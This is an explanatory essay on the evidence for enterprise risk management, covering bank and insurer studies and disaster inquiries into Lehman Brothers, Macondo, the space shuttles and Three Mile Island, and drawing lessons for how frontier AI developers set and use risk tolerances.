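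They then measured each bank's tail risk, which is the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on those days. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was followed by 5.4% less tail risk the next year, or 13.2% less when they compared each bank only with itself in other years. For the average bank, that would mean a fall of about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored higher beforehand had 10.6% less tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits.

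These gains are modest. In the crisis years, the lower tail risk and the smaller share of bad loans seemed to go mainly with better oversight by the board's risk committee, and the higher profits with a risk officer whose pay was closer to the chief executive's. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one no longer set a bank apart. Banks with stronger risk functions also seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that result disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for bank size.

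Something else, such as a cautious culture, can also produce both a strong risk function and low risk. In a made-up example, half of all banks are cautious and lose 4% on their worst days, the other half are bold and lose 6%, and risk officers make no difference to either. If 80% of the cautious banks but only 20% of the bold ones have strong risk officers, the banks with strong officers will lose 4.4% on average and the others 5.6%. Comparing each bank with itself over time solves this problem if the bank's caution never changes, but not if a scare leads it to cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year.

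To deal with that, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from the changes that other banks of similar size made after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Those changes shouldn't depend on the mood at the bank itself. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk, but Ellul and Yerramilli think both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate. They also found, discouragingly for risk reviews, that the banks that did worst in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks in the years that followed and didn't strengthen them any faster.

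The worst 5% of trading days come to about a dozen a year, so this kind of tail risk has a base rate, unlike the billion-dollar attack in the example of the invented developer. The sample also includes only banks that were among the 100 largest at the end of 2007, so it leaves out any that had already failed or been sold.

Studies of insurers usually use Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. *The Value of Enterprise Risk Management* (Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011) found that American insurers with ERM programmes were worth roughly 20% more on this measure. An earlier version of the study (Hoyt, 2008) put the difference at about 17%. Bohnert, Gatzert and colleagues (2018) used ERM ratings of European insurers from the rating agency Standard & Poor's and found a benefit of about 6.5%. McShane, Nair and Rustambekov (2011) also used Standard & Poor's ratings,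 but found that insurers gained value from better traditional risk management and no more from going on to full ERM.

A 20% premium would be a very large return on setting up some committees and appointing a chief risk officer, and ERM may not account for all of it. In their 2010 working paper, Hoyt and Liebenberg found that insurers were more likely to adopt ERM if they were larger, had less debt and had more institutional shareholders. They modelled the decision to adopt ERM together with its effect, but this helps only as far as they understood why insurers adopt it. Researchers in this field have also often had to infer that a company uses ERM from its appointment of a chief risk officer, who may be doing an existing job under a new title.

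None of these studies measures harm to anyone outside the company. Shareholders gain whether a company avoids a loss or passes it to somebody else. Ellul and Yerramilli found the most tail risk at the largest banks, and suggested these banks expected the government to rescue them.

### Three questions for four industries

Official inquiries give a much closer view of how the tools work inside an organisation, and can show what went wrong. Because governments order these inquiries after failures, they can't show how often the tools succeed.

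| Disaster | Was the risk on the list? | Was the number wrong? | Did anyone set aside a correct warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Partly, because the stress tests left out some of the riskiest assets | Yes, because the total omitted a very large investment | Yes, repeatedly |
| Macondo oil well, 2010 | Yes, but as a threat to cost and schedule | No probability of a blowout guided the decisions | Yes, a failed pressure test |
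| Space shuttles, 1986 and 2003 | Yes, both times | Yes, the managers' figure was over 1,000 times too low | Yes, both times |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes, in general terms | Not clearly, but it was far too certain | A warning never reached the operators |

### Lehman's movable limit

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 spread the crisis around the world, expressed its risk appetite in dollars. Lehman Brothers' *2007 Risk Appetite Limit* (2007), an internal presentation, explains the calculation. Lehman's staff subtracted the $3.35 billion they thought a downturn would cost from the planned revenue of $19.65 billion, which left $16.3 billion. They calculated that Lehman needed $13 billion to earn its shareholders a 10% return, after cutting jobs and bonuses. Lehman could therefore afford to lose $3.3 billion on its investments, and the staff proposed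 this as the new limit. The old limit was $2.3 billion, and Lehman was already using $2.5 billion.

This method lets a bank risk more if it plans to earn more, though it looks prudent because a bank that still earns 10% after its losses is in no danger. Lehman also assumed that its businesses wouldn't all lose money at once, so it subtracted $1.45 billion for diversification from their separate limits, which added up to $4.75 billion. In 2008 the businesses did lose money at the same time, and Lehman reported losses of $2.8 billion in one quarter and $3.9 billion in the next.

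The court handling Lehman's bankruptcy appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. In *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, Valukas (2010) found that Lehman raised its risk appetite limit three times in a year, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. Between May and August 2007, it also left a $2.3 billion stake in a property company, Archstone, out of the total it compared with that limit. Including the stake would have shown immediately that Lehman was over the limit. In July 2007, Lehman's risk staff told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised the bank, that risk appetite was its true, hard limit.

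Lehman also limited how much it could put into one kind of business, but it exceeded those limits by 70% in commercial property and by 100% in loans to heavily indebted companies. Its monthly stress tests excluded commercial property and private equity, so managers had no regular way to see how much Lehman would lose if those markets collapsed.

Lehman Brothers' risk alarms worked. An automatic email, *Risk Appetite and VaR Limit Excess Notification for COB 29-Oct-2007 (FI)* (2007), told staff that European currency trading was at 123% of its limit and had last been within it a week earlier. But two weeks before the bankruptcy, a risk manager wrote to a colleague that his department had lacked authority and the business side had dominated decisions.

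Valukas found no claim over risk management strong enough to take to court, because Lehman had set the limits itself and its managers could legally exceed them. He did find claims that strong over its misleading accounts. Lehman had used an accounting device to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which let it report in mid-2008 that its assets were 12.1 times its capital instead of 13.9. A senior employee told Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, about the device on 12 June 2008. Ernst & Young met the board's audit committee the next day and didn't mention it.

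Other firms did better with similar tools. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank supervisors from five countries, compared large financial firms in March 2008. It reported that the firms that avoided the worst losses tended to share information about risk across the whole firm and to rely on several measures of risk instead of one.

### Macondo's missing column

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven people and spilling millions of barrels of oil. BP's team had a risk register for the well. Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to the presidential commission on the spill, reported in 2011 that the team had used it to consider how each problem would affect cost and schedule, but not safety. A team that scores severity this way can rank a stuck drill pipe above a leak that might kill the crew.

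The register also had little to do with the decisions that mattered most. BP's engineers changed their plan for closing off the well several times in the final days, and the commission found no sign that anyone had formally assessed the risks of those changes. On the last evening, the crew lowered the pressure in the well to check that the cement at the bottom would hold. Pressure kept building in the drill pipe, and they should have concluded from this that the well was leaking. Instead, they accepted a theory that explained the reading away, got a better result from a different pipe, and carried on.

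Four months before the Macondo blowout, another rig owned by the same contractor, Transocean, narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the North Sea. Transocean prepared a presentation on the lessons, but the commission found that it never reached the Macondo crew.

Executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the blowout, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. Falls and crushed fingers are common enough to count, but they have different causes from blowouts, so a good injury record is almost no evidence that a blowout is unlikely. An independent panel had warned BP in 2007 against judging the risk of major accidents by injury rates, after an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery. A frontier developer would make the same mistake if it treated its model's refusals of crude requests as evidence that the model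 would resist skilled attackers.

### The shuttle's two sets of odds

NASA's list of hazards was better than BP's. From 1982, NASA classed the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets as parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In 1985, after finding serious damage to a seal, officials placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived the constraint for every flight until *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. The night before that launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but managers overruled them.

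The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

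NASA's managers even had something like a base rate. About 1 in 25 earlier rocket flights had failed, and Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. But NASA argued in one document that a vehicle carrying people must have a probability of success very close to 1. Feynman asked whether that meant it *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be. The invented developer could easily confuse its tolerance with its estimate in the same way, because the two sit next to each other in the register and use the same units.

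NASA flew the shuttles 135 times and lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, each with seven people aboard, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about 39% if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, but about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. Even the engineers may have underestimated the risk of the earliest flights, which NASA analysts later put at about 1 in 10.

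NASA drew the wrong lesson from its near misses. When hot gas burned a third of the way through a seal and the shuttle survived, managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to burn at all, so any damage meant something was wrong. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off during *Columbia*'s launch and hit its wing. NASA's design rules forbade this, but foam had come off on so many flights that managers treated it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers turned them down.

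### What the reactor study got right

The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen and published in 1975, was the first large attempt to calculate the risk from a nuclear plant step by step. It estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year. Its summary for the public added that 100 American plants were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

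Critics attacked both the number and the comparison. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the group couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of total risk reliable. In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted.

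The study was more useful on how an accident would begin. Regulators had worried most about a large pipe breaking, but Rasmussen's team calculated that small leaks, minor equipment failures and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island followed that pattern. Some pumps stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. After a near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977, engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to warn operators against cutting off the water too soon, but it hadn't sent the warning by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

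It is still hard to say whether 1 in 20,000 was wrong. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate roughly one core should have melted. Five have, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. But Rasmussen's team had analysed two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American plants have had one melted core in nearly 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22%.

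Fukushima is clearer evidence of what can go wrong with such an analysis. In 2008, staff at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach the site. The company asked for more study and put off building defences. In 2011, a tsunami of about that height flooded almost all the backup generators at once, so an analyst who had treated their failures as independent would have been badly wrong.

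### "The risk management of nothing"

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, thinks the fault lies in the design of ERM, not just in careless use. *The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) argues that the security ERM provides is limited at best and illusory at worst. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012) explains his reasoning. A company is supposed to work like a thermostat, with staff measuring each risk, comparing it with the company's risk appetite and correcting any excess. But a company has no single appetite, because its salespeople and auditors want different things. Outsiders also need to be able to check the system, so staff turn each risk into a control, with documents to prove that the control exists.

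Producing these documents is comforting, but it takes so much work that staff have little time for the less comfortable task of imagining what else might go wrong. Power also objects that each company examines its own risks and nobody examines the connections between companies. He would like ERM to borrow from business continuity planning, in which specialists from different departments work out together how to keep going after a disaster.

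Macondo fits this argument well, since BP had a register that outsiders could have inspected but that did little for safety. Lehman fits only in part. According to Valukas, the bank used its risk system to impress investors, rating agencies and regulators, as Power would expect. But its managers ignored the rules rather than getting lost in paperwork or following them mechanically. Power wants a company's risk appetite to come from continuing discussion among people with different values. Lehman's limit was open to discussion, and the bank raised it three times in a year, but it would have done better to obey the original limit of $2.3 billion.

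*Artefacts of risk management*, an essay in *Risk & Regulation*, accepts that well-designed checklists save lives in cockpits and operating theatres. A pilot uses a checklist when making a decision, whereas a risk register also serves as a record for people who will judge the company later, and that purpose can displace its use in decisions. An AI developer's stopping condition works like a pilot's checklist only if staff use it when they decide on a release.

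### What enforcement adds

The best evidence for these tools is the record of American nuclear power after 1979. Within weeks of the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the other plants of the same make shut down for changes. The operators set up their own inspection body that year, and from 1988 the commission asked each operator to look for weaknesses in its plant with the kind of analysis Rasmussen had used. No American reactor core has melted since the accident. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. It can't explain all of them, because training and equipment also improved over the same period.

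The record of American core melts is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Three Mile Island happened after roughly 400 American reactor-years, and about 4,500 more have passed without another core melt. If the earlier rate was 1 in 400 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without another would be less than 1 in 50,000 unless safety had improved. But a single accident in 400 reactor-years is also compatible with a rate as low as about 1 in 16,000, which would give a 75% chance of the same later record with no improvement. The fall in near misses is better evidence of progress because there are more of them.

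Enforcement was weaker in the other three industries. The SEC supervised Lehman under a voluntary programme. It closed the programme after the bank collapsed, and its chairman admitted that voluntary regulation didn't work. The agency that oversaw offshore drilling also collected the government's revenue from it, and the government broke the agency up after Macondo. NASA was responsible for both the shuttle's safety and its launch schedule. Four industries are too few to prove that enforcement made the difference, but the pattern should worry anyone relying on the White House Accord, which is also voluntary. Regulators can also write rules that lack substance. Airmic's *Risk appetite of something or nothing?* reports that Power criticised regulators as well as companies for empty statements about risk.

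### Which lessons carry over to AI developers

In all four industries, somebody knew about the danger beforehand, so AI developers have reason to spend less effort on lengthening their registers and more on what they do when an entry looks bad. Lehman's board would have learned a lot from a single page that showed each increase in the risk limit next to the amount of risk at the time, and listed everything the calculation left out. The invented developer's board could ask for the same page every quarter, and the directors would see at once if the tolerance had gone from 0.001 to 0.002 just after the estimate did.

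The legal lesson from Lehman also applies to AI developers. A company can usually exceed its own risk limits without breaking the law, but it can get into serious trouble for misreporting its exposure. California's SB 53 similarly forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A published tolerance may therefore restrain a developer mainly by making it legally risky to lie about its risk estimate.

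The *Reactor Safety Study* suggests that a developer should trust a risk model's ranking of the paths to disaster more than its estimate of the total risk, but this lesson is less secure for AI. Rasmussen's team had years of records on how often pumps, valves and generators failed, and engineers knew how these parts fitted together because they had designed them. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such blueprint of a model's internal workings, which emerge from training instead of being designed part by part. A ranking of AI risks may therefore be little more reliable than the opinions that went into it.

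Technical lessons may also go out of date faster in AI than in nuclear power. A nuclear plant runs for 40 years or more, so what its operator learned about relief valves from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stayed useful for decades. A developer that replaces its model every six months would go through 80 models in 40 years. Lessons about one model's filters may apply to only the next few models, but lessons about how managers act under deadline pressure will probably last much longer.

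AI Frontiers concludes that financial markets are a better source of techniques than slow-changing industries such as nuclear power. Finance does change quickly, but its risk models performed badly in the 2008 crisis. *Risk management the revealing hand* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2016) cites the criticism by Nassim Taleb and others that almost all of them failed to signal the huge losses. An AI developer would benefit from warnings as prompt as a bank's daily ones, but should be wary of trusting the numbers as much as banks do.

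AI Frontiers also points out that many AI risks involve an adversary, and recommends learning from cybersecurity. An engineer who has tested a relief valve 1,000 times can estimate how often it will stick next year, but a developer whose filters have stopped 1,000 attacks knows much less about the next one, because attackers look for gaps in the safeguards.
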